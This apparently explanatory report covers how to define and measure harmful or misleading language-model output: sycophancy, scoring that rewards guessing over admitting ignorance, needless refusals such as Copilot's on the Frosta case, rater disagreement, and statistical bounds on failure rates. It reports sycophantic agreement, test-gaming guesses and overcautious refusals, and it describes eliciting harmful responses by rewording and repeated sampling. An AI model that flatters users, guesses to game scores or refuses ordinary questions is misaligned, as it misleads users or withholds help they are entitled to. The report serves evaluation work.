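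Sycophancy means agreeing with the user against the evidence. Reese and colleagues describe models that echo users' beliefs, leave their mistakes uncorrected and switch to a wrong answer in mathematics when a user disputes the right one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too sycophantic. A single response may not reveal sycophancy, because a model that praises a user's business plan might have praised it whoever wrote it. A tester can check by sending the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and comparing the responses.

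Under Reese and colleagues' criteria, a response to the man with psychosis fails if it either validates or challenges his delusion. A good response does neither and suggests that he seek professional help. Training the model to disagree more, the obvious remedy for sycophancy, would therefore not suit his case.

### Why scoring sustains hallucination

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text, but some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that would help it rule out wrong answers. They show that, roughly speaking, a model's rate of false statements is at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements when sorting valid ones from errors. This implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong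 after the first stage, even if the text contains no errors.

The second stage could train the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because a correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions and both answer 700 correctly. On the remaining 300, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 10% right.

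| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with one point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 700 | 0 | 300 | 700 | 700 |
| Guessing model | 730 | 270 | 0 | 730 | 460 |

The guessing model ranks higher under the usual scoring despite its 270 false answers, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring version will tend to pick one that guesses.

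Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence level t, stating it in the instructions, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, as in the table, and with t = 0.9 it is nine points. They want to add this rule to the tests on which developers already compete, since a separate hallucination test would do little to offset the reward for guessing everywhere else.

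The mathematics of the scoring argument is hard to dispute, and Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. It is less clear how much hallucination in actual products comes from the way tests are scored. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", which shows that the incentive exists but not how strongly it affects training. There may also be other causes that new scoring rules would not change. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate responses for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

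A test that gives zero for both a falsehood and an admission of ignorance in effect counts anything other than a correct answer as a failure. That would be a poor definition for the shop, where "I don't know, please ask our staff" delays a customer by a few minutes and a wrong deadline can cost her $120. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users.

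### Three hard cases

Needless refusals can do harm. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Microsoft's Copilot about the Frosta case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients, Copilot replied that the topic was off-limits, though the case was one of the biggest news stories in Norway. The refusal contained no false statements about the case, so a definition limited to false or misleading statements would not cover it. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that a refusal may make someone in a mental health crisis feel dismissed or keep them from getting help they need.

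The EBU and BBC left refusals out of their failure rates. This made little difference because the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, but it could matter a great deal for a more cautious model. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Its developer then trains it to refuse more often, and it now refuses 150 of those 200 questions along with 100 that it used to answer correctly. Of the 750 remaining answers, 50 are wrong, so the failure rate has fallen from 20% to 6.7%, but if refusals count as failures, it has risen to 30%. Reporting wrong answers and refusals separately avoids having to decide whether a refusal is a failure.

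A definition of harmful or misleading output might excuse an error if the response warns that it could be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time. These figures imply that about 44% of all answers were wrong, and that excusing the hedged errors would lower the failure rate to about 33%.

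Whether a warning should excuse an error depends on whether it helps the reader. In this study warnings helped a little, but someone who believed only the unhedged answers would still have been wrong two times in five. If the definition of failure excluded every error that came with a warning, a company could also reduce its failure rate to zero by adding "I may be mistaken" to every response, without making any answer more reliable. A warning can also omit the most important caveat. When asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, the assistant Perplexity gave a range of 10,000 to 100,000 and noted that the figures were not officially confirmed, but it didn't mention that they came from an early forecast rather than a count of deaths.

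A conversation can be harmful even when no single response in it is. Suppose a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks a chatbot every few minutes whether her front door is locked, and each time it reminds her that she has just checked and that the door is locked. Each response is true and kind, but a hundred of them may strengthen the compulsion. Jafari and colleagues had psychiatrists assess the risk of reinforcing obsessive behaviour, among other risks. A judge who sees each response on its own will find no failure, while one who reads the whole conversation may call the hundredth response a failure but would find it difficult to say which response began the harm. In such cases it may make more sense to count failing conversations than failing responses.

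### The argument that harm belongs to the use

The difficulty of judging a response on its own leads some people to a more general objection, that no text is harmful in itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a response harms anyone depends on who reads it and what they do with it.
2. The same response can reach different readers, who use it in different ways.
3. The text is identical each time, so the text alone cannot explain why it harms one reader and not another.
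4. Harm therefore belongs to the use and not to the text, and a model has no probability of producing harmful output until someone describes the use.

A nurse and someone planning an overdose can ask the same question about the maximum dose of a painkiller and receive the same answer. Jafari and colleagues similarly observe that in mental health, a response may help one user and harm another because of user characteristics that the people judging the response cannot see.

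Even the truth of a response can depend on context. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. *Wrong with Confidence* tested models on questions that left out a detail needed to identify their subject. The models' answers were wrong 52.0% of the time, and only 5.7% of them stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail first.

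Some texts are more dangerous than others, and the argument goes too far if it implies otherwise. Poison harms only people who take it, and how much depends on their weight and health, but it still makes sense to label the bottle. Similarly, working instructions for a bomb are more likely to do harm than a recipe for soup across almost any realistic mix of readers. The argument does show that a claim about harm needs some assumption about the readers, even if that assumption is often unstated.

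A definition of harmful or misleading output can specify the context in which the output is judged. The EBU and BBC, for instance, told their journalists to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, and to ask whether a non-expert could understand it. Reese and colleagues specified the context more narrowly by assuming that the user has psychosis and asking seven yes-or-no questions about each response. Two people each made 448 judgements across 64 responses, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

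If a company can't tell which users are in which situation, it can average over them. Suppose 2% of the people who send a certain prompt have psychosis, and the model's usual response would be harmful to them and to nobody else. Then each time the model gives that response, there is a 2% chance that it reaches one of them, even though the text is always the same. But the company would need a good estimate of that percentage, which is often hard to get.

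Experts may disagree even when the context is fixed. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists use a shared scoring guide to rate 360 responses to invented mental health messages. The intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently raters score the same items and is 1 when they agree perfectly, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they expressed different ideas of good care, with some emphasising immediate safety and others keeping the person engaged.

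These results conflict less than they seem to. Reese and colleagues covered one condition, asked yes-or-no questions and rewrote the criteria that people had disagreed on in a trial. Jafari and colleagues covered many conditions and used five-point scales, which leave more room for judgement. A narrow definition can therefore make a failure probability measurable, at least for one kind of user. But agreement between two people on whether a response challenges a delusion doesn't show that challenging it is harmful. Another psychiatrist could apply the same criterion perfectly and still think it mistaken.

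### How far the definition moves the number

The EBU and BBC's study shows how much the choice of definition can matter. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common news questions in 14 languages. The questions came from audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Then 271 journalists reviewed 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had produced them.

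The journalists rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. The possible ratings for each criterion were no issues, some issues or significant issues. An accuracy error was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

| Share of responses with a significant issue | All four | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
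|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Accuracy, apart from quotations | 17% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Adding errors in direct quotations raises the overall accuracy figure from 17% to 20%. Including minor issues has a much larger effect. 48% of responses have some inaccuracy outside quotations, and 81% have an issue of some kind. The failure rate for the same 2,709 responses therefore ranges from 14% to 81%, depending on the definition.

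The definition also changes which assistant looks worst. Gemini had by far the most responses with a significant issue, but mostly because it gave poor sources or none. It had the lowest rate of significant accuracy issues of the four, excluding quotations. A newspaper worried about false attributions would have good reason to avoid Gemini, but a reader who cared only about factual accuracy would have little reason to prefer the others, since the differences in accuracy were small.

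There is reason to be cautious about the rates. All four products have changed since 2025, and the broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Their journalists may also be stricter about sourcing than most readers. These problems have little effect on the comparison between definitions, since it uses the same judgements throughout.

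### When raters disagree

Even with a fixed written definition, whether an output counts as harmful can depend on who applies it. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters. The conversation counts as a failure under a simple-majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule, and a panel of only the white raters would not have reached even a simple majority. The groups were small, with 23 Black and 25 white raters, so their percentages are uncertain.

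Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the reasons behind such disagreements. They used 350 chatbot conversations, each of which 123 people had rated for safety, and built a simple model of each rater's decisions to see which features of a conversation led that person to call it unsafe. They found three main reasons:

- Some raters misread the task. They marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something offensive, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's response.
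- The instructions were ambiguous. They did not settle whether a chatbot that changes the subject has responded safely, or whether it may ask a follow-up question about a harmful topic.
- Groups of raters had different priorities. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, raters with a college education tended to call this unsafe medical advice, and those with less education tended to call it safe.

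When people misapply the definition because they misread the task, clearer instructions can help. A more precise definition can resolve some ambiguities. Where people have different values, someone has to decide whose judgement counts. These three reasons for disagreement can be hard to tell apart in practice, especially since Oesterling and colleagues inferred them from patterns in the ratings.

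Language models used as judges also disagree with one another. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses about drugs and weapons, and each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of them. Suppose two judges disagree on 15% of responses. If each is the stricter one in half of those cases, their failure rates are the same. If one is always stricter, their rates differ by 15 percentage points, for example 5% and 20%.

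People disagree less about the most extreme cases. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, on a scale from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking). Ratings varied most for prompts in the middle to upper range, such as a question about which objects appear most often in academic studies of self-harm. The raters judged only prompts, but the same pattern probably holds for responses. A company that counts only flagrant failures, such as instructions for trafficking children, can therefore expect its judges to agree more often than one that counts every questionable piece of health advice.

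## Which probability is meant: per prompt, on average, or over a whole deployment

Even if the shop and its judges agree on which responses count as failures, "the chatbot has a 1% chance of failing" could refer to one particular question, the average question, or a year of use. These three probabilities can differ by a factor of thousands for the same chatbot.

### From one prompt to a whole deployment

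The per-prompt failure probability p(x) is the chance that one sampled response to a fixed prompt x is a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call it query-risk. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) try to bound it in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*.

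"Fixed" means that the exact wording stays the same. Angell and colleagues used a separate model to reword harmful questions 25 times each. They estimated that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful response when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the rewording most likely to produce a harmful response, the estimate was 19%. A typical rewording changes the probability less than this worst case out of 25, but a probability measured on one wording may still be a poor guide to the probability for another.

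The failure rate averages p(x) over the prompts the model receives in use:

failure rate = Σ D(x) × p(x), summed over all prompts x

Here D(x) is the share of prompts that are x, so the rate changes when customers ask different things. An average over another set of prompts is a different number. For instance, in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports error rates on deliberately difficult conversations and notes that they "are not representative of average production traffic".

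Say the shop's chatbot receives 100 questions on a certain day:

| Question | Number asked | Per-prompt failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 50 | 0.01% |
| Delivery times | 30 | 0.1% |
| Return deadline | 19 | 1% |
| Returning a sale item | 1 | 40% |

The failure rate is 0.625%, and the single question about a sale item contributes 64% of it.

The worst-prompt probability is the highest p(x) in a sample of prompts, here 40%. It means little without the sample size, because a larger sample is more likely to include a prompt with a high p(x). If 1% of questions are about sale items, ten random questions have a 10% chance of including one, and 100 have a 63% chance.

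Jones and colleagues also measure the behaviour frequency, which is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold. This shows how many prompts cause failures routinely. With a threshold of 10%, the shop's behaviour frequency is 1%. With a threshold of 0.5%, it is 20%, because the questions about the return deadline now count too. Angell and colleagues show that if the behaviour frequency is f, the chance that at least one of n random prompts exceeds the threshold is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

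The deployment failure probability is the chance of at least one failure over all responses. Each response has probability 1 − p(xᵢ) of not failing. If the responses are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that none fails.

| Quantity | Formula | The shop's day |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt failure probability | p(x) | 0.01% to 40% |
| Failure rate | Σ D(x) p(x) | 0.625% |
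| Worst-prompt probability | max p(xᵢ) | 40% |
| Behaviour frequency | share of prompts with p(x) > τ | 1% for τ = 10% |
| Deployment failure probability | 1 − ∏ (1 − p(xᵢ)) | 52% |

Jones and colleagues call the last of these "aggregate risk", which has nothing to do with the aggregate risk in the banking guidance.

These quantities are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models and sampled 10,000 responses to each request. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when each request got a single greedy response. The 74% is the share of requests that failed at least once, rather than the share of responses that were harmful. A model could reach that figure while refusing nearly every time, because a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each response has a 63% chance of being counted. The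 comparison also changes both the number of responses and the decoding method, since the repeated samples used a temperature of 1. Still, repeated sampling revealed a difference between models that the greedy test missed. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% under greedy decoding, but failed at least once on only 64% of the requests.

### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose model A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each prompt, while model B always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest.

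| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 random prompts | 63% | 63% |
| Worst-prompt probability among those prompts | 0.01% | 100% if they include a faulty prompt, otherwise zero |
| Behaviour frequency with a threshold of 50% | zero | 0.01% |
| Chance that a prompt that failed once fails again | 0.01% | 100% |

Under either model, a response to a randomly drawn prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, so the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 such responses is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63% for both. A tester who draws prompts at random and samples one response to each therefore can't tell the models apart, however many prompts she tries. She can tell them apart by resending a prompt that failed, because model A will almost certainly answer it properly and model B will fail every time.

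The two models need different repairs. The developer of model B can look for what the faulty prompts have in common, such as an old help page, and correct it or block those prompts. Blocking prompts would not help with model A, because every prompt is equally likely to fail. Its developer has to change the model or its settings, or check the responses. One such check is to sample two responses to each prompt and refer the question to a person if the responses disagree. With model A, both would be wrong only once in 100 million prompts, but with model B, both would be wrong whenever one was.

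The models also differ when someone is trying to cause a failure. Once a user finds a prompt that makes model B fail and posts it online, anyone can use it. Model A has no such prompt, but 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and 50,000 have a 99% chance. Limiting the number of attempts therefore protects model A much better than model B.

Real models fall somewhere between the two. Jones and colleagues tested requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They found that the deployment failure probability could be high even when no single request had a high chance of eliciting them, which resembles model A. Angell and colleagues tried rewordings and found some of the unevenness of model B.

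### The expected number of failures and the chance of any

The expected number of failures is the number of responses times the failure rate. For a million responses that each fail with a probability of one in a million, it is exactly 1. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

If the failures are independent, a day has a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. The average is 1 because the days with several failures offset the days with none.

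The expected number of harmful outputs and the chance of at least one are nearly equal when both are small. If one response in a million is harmful, the expected number in 10,000 responses is 0.01 and the chance of at least one is just under 1%. People therefore often use the expected number to approximate the chance, but this becomes inaccurate as the expected number approaches 1. A footnote in Angell and colleagues' paper uses the approximation for a million prompts a day, where the expected number is 1, and so gives the chance of a harmful output as about 1 instead of 0.63. The error doesn't affect their results, but a company that made it would expect a harmful output every day and might take a day without one as a sign that the model had improved.

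In very large deployments, the probability of at least one failure stops being informative. In a product as busy as ChatGPT, a model that fails once in a million responses and one that fails once in 100 million are both practically certain to fail on any given day, but the expected number of failures is a hundred times higher for the first. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) therefore estimates failure probabilities to project how many incidents to expect under sustained use.

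### When failures come together

The formula for the deployment failure probability assumes that responses are independent once the per-prompt probabilities are known. This is roughly true for a fixed model and fixed prompts, because the software samples tokens separately for each response. But nobody knows the probabilities in advance, and whatever makes one higher than expected often raises many others too. Broadwater treats independence as a practical approximation and warns that uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if shared factors in the model or service make responses correlated.

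Every user of a product may get the same model, so one bad update can reach all of them within days. OpenAI rolled out its sycophantic GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began a full rollback on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A more recent update had a smaller effect. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

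Faults can also affect some users much more than others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that from 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, which made the responses worse. After a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. The share also depended on where customers bought access, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

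The same average failure rate can affect customers differently, depending on whether failures cluster by customer. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and every customer makes 100. If the fault occurs independently on each request, 55% of customers encounter it at least once, most of them only once. If it affects either all of a customer's requests or none, only 0.8% of customers encounter it, but every answer they get is faulty. Those customers can't get a good answer by asking again, as customers in the first case usually can.

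Shared faults also change how much the total number of failures varies from year to year. Suppose a bank's chatbot answers a million questions a year and fails 100 times a year on average. That average could come from a constant failure rate of 1 in 10,000. It could also come from a chatbot that averages 50 failures in most years, but 550 in the one year out of ten when it gets a bad update. In a third case, the chatbot fails only in the bad years, about 1,000 times in each.

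| | Constant failure rate | More failures in bad years | Failures only in bad years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 150 | 300 |
| Chance of more than 200 failures in a year | practically zero | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of no failures in a year | practically zero | practically zero | 90% |

As with the ten bank models that shared a data feed, shared faults can make a failure-free year more likely and a terrible year more likely too. If N is the number of failures in a year, n the number of responses, p that year's failure rate and p̄ its long-run average, then for rare failures

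variance of N ≈ n p̄ + n² × variance of p

The term n p̄ is the variance due to chance, and the rest comes from changes in the failure rate. Chance matters less as a deployment grows. With 100 million questions and a constant rate, the bank would have 10,000 failures give or take 100, a spread of 1%. In the middle column the spread would still be 150% of the average, because a bad update affects the extra questions too. For the same reason, sampling more responses from one version before release gives a more precise estimate of that version's failure rate but doesn't show how high the next version's might be.

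When many companies build on the same model, they can share its faults. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes a common worry about "unexpected, correlated shocks" when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises the strongest form of the concern, that institutions using the same model make perfectly correlated errors. This is probably too strong for language models, since two banks can set up the same model differently. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether shared models lead to the same people getting bad outcomes everywhere. Sharing training data reliably made this worse, but the results for large pre-trained models were mixed and depended on how developers adapted them. Still, if two banks' chatbots run on the same model, a customer who checks one against the other gets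 less reassurance than she may think.

### Choosing the quantity for a decision

If a bank wants to know whether its chatbot answers one important question reliably, such as what an overdraft costs, it needs the per-prompt failure probability for several phrasings of that question. If it is choosing between two suppliers for everyday customer service, the failure rate is usually the better guide, because multiplying it by the number of questions gives the expected number of wrong answers. The behaviour frequency helps a developer judge how much there is to repair. In the example above, it would show that there are faulty prompts to look for with model B but none with model A.

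Attackers choose their prompts, so an average over ordinary customers is a poor measure of what attackers can achieve. The worst-prompt probability is more useful here, provided that the company considers a realistic number of prompts for an attacker and how often the attacker can try each one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

Jones and colleagues point out that for some risks a single failure can be catastrophic. A developer deciding whether to release a model that might explain how to make a chemical weapon therefore needs to know the deployment failure probability. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion independent responses below 5%, the failure rate must be less than about one in 20 billion. Counting failures in a test is not enough to estimate a rate this low.

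A bank that sets aside money for refunds needs to know the expected number of failures and how much that number varies from year to year. If each wrong answer costs $30, the bank in the middle column pays $3,000 a year on average but $16,500 in a bad year. Releasing updates to a few customers first can make bad years rarer, but only if someone notices the fault at that stage. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on a small number of users first, but they seemed to like it.

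## What can be learned by counting failures in tests

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to sample responses, have a judge mark the failures, and count them. Suppose the shop tests its chatbot on 1,000 prompts picked at random from real use, and 40 of the responses fail. The estimated failure rate is then 4%. Another 1,000 prompts would probably give a slightly different count, so the shop also needs to know how far the true rate could be from 4%.

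### Intervals around a count

If each of n responses fails independently with the same probability p, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. The estimate k/n typically differs from the true rate by about one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.62 percentage points for the shop. With many failures, the distribution is close to a bell-shaped normal curve, and the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate in about 95% of tests. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore k/n ± 1.96 standard errors, or 2.8% to 5.2% for the shop. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting standard errors of this kind with every test of a language model.

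This method is unreliable when failures are rare. If the shop finds no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the chatbot could still fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so few were close to zero, where the problem is worst. For a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 responses, an interval from a test of 1,000 responses contains the true rate only about 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such tests find no failures.

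The exact interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial formula directly. Its upper end is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is 2.5%. Its lower end is the rate at which the probability of seeing that number or more is 2.5%. Whatever the true rate is, at least 95% of intervals constructed this way contain it.

| Failures in 1,000 tests | Estimate | Usual interval | Exact interval |
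|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.01% to 0.79% | 0.11% to 1.02% |
| 40 | 4% | 2.8% to 5.2% | 2.9% to 5.4% |

Exact intervals are often wider than necessary, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer two alternatives whose average coverage is closer to 95%. But an interval with good average coverage can still miss the true failure rate too often for some values of that rate. For a claim about safety, the extra width of the exact interval seems acceptable because its coverage guarantee holds at every failure rate.

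### When a test finds no failures

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small. The result is known as the rule of three. If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. With one failure the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. The table above has 3.7/n for no failures because the exact interval is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end.

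| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Daily failures at that rate, with a billion responses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | one in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 1 |

Jones and colleagues report that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, so most clean results belong in the top two rows. A developer with 3,000 clean tests can claim only that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. Even then, a product that answers a billion prompts a day could fail up to 1,000 times a day.

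If a chatbot passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. This bound is easy to mistake for an estimate of the rate. A chatbot that fails on average once in 3,000 responses has a 37% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and one that fails once in a billion will almost certainly pass, so a clean result is poor evidence about which of the two was tested. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many repeated tests. It is not the probability that the tested chatbot's failure rate is below 0.1%, although people often read confidence intervals this way. Calculating that probability requires a further assumption about which rates were likely before the test.

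Tests are much better at refuting a claim of safety than at supporting one. If a chatbot failed only once in a billion responses, the chance of seeing any failure in 3,000 tests would be three in a million. A single failure is therefore enough to reject that claim, provided that the judge marked it correctly. The shop can then repair the fault, but it needs fresh prompts for the next test. If it reruns the same 3,000 prompts, a clean result mainly confirms that the repair worked on the prompt that failed.

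### Why related tests count for less

The rule of three assumes independent tests. A shop that wants 3,000 test prompts might write 300 questions and ask a language model to reword each one in ten ways. If the chatbot treats all ten wordings alike, the shop has learned no more than it would have from 300 prompts.

Miller accounts for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. If sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score, then

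clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. A product is positive when the model does better than average on both questions or worse than average on both. If questions in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models on three common tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in different languages. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so dividing the number of questions by the square of Miller's ratio gives roughly the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

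| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives much less information by this measure. These are tests of ability, and Miller's ratios don't show how strongly rare, harmful responses cluster.

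When a test has no failures, clustered standard errors don't help, because every score equals the average and the formula gives zero. Bowyer and colleagues also found that in small samples, clustered intervals contain the true rate less often than they should. A cautious alternative is to apply the rule of three to groups, each made up of all the wordings of one question. If the shop picked its 300 questions independently and no wording of any question produced a failure, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. This holds however strongly the wordings depend on each other, because the average share of failures in a group can't exceed the chance that the group contains any. If the wordings were fully independent, the bound would be 0.1%, but the shop can't determine that from a test with no failures.

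Repeated responses to one prompt raise the same problem. For model A from the previous section, which is equally likely to fail on every prompt, a second response to a prompt is as informative as a response to a new one. For model B, which always fails on a few prompts and never on the rest, a second response adds nothing. For cases in between, Miller divides the variance of a score into differences between questions and randomness within each question. Sampling K responses to each of n questions gives

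variance of the average = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n

Repeating each question more times reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, collecting two responses per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. No amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds.

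Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, or more than 3 million responses per model. If every response from one model had been clean, the upper bound on the failure probability for any one request would have been 0.03%. For harmful requests in general, the cautious bound would have been about 1%, even if the 313 were a random sample of them, because the responses to each request form a single group and there are only 313 groups.

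Whether repetition is worthwhile therefore depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is wider because it includes the chance involved in which questions were in the test. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

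NIST also used a statistical model to separate the variance between questions from the variance between repeated answers to the same question. Language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the tables, their results varied more from question to question but less when a model answered the same question again. A tester with money for more responses would do better to spend it on new questions for the tables, while repeating questions would help more on the fallacies than on the tables. The method makes more assumptions than a simple average does, but the tester can check some of them against the data.

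Many published comparisons leave all this out. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, two scores of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, recommends diverse test items in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), partly because diversity makes quirks shared by the items less likely to affect the result.

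### The case against testing for very low failure rates

Long before language models, engineers asked whether testing could show that software was safe enough to fly an aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argued that it could not, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar case the same year. The argument goes roughly like this:

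1. The only evidence about the failure rate comes from testing the finished system.
2. The tests resemble real use.
3. Failures are independent, and the failure probability stays the same throughout.
4. It follows that a claim of a failure rate below p needs about 3/p clean tests.
5. When p is very small, nobody has the time or money for 3/p tests.
6. Nobody can therefore show that a very low failure rate has been achieved.

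Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester would wait 1.1 million years on average to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

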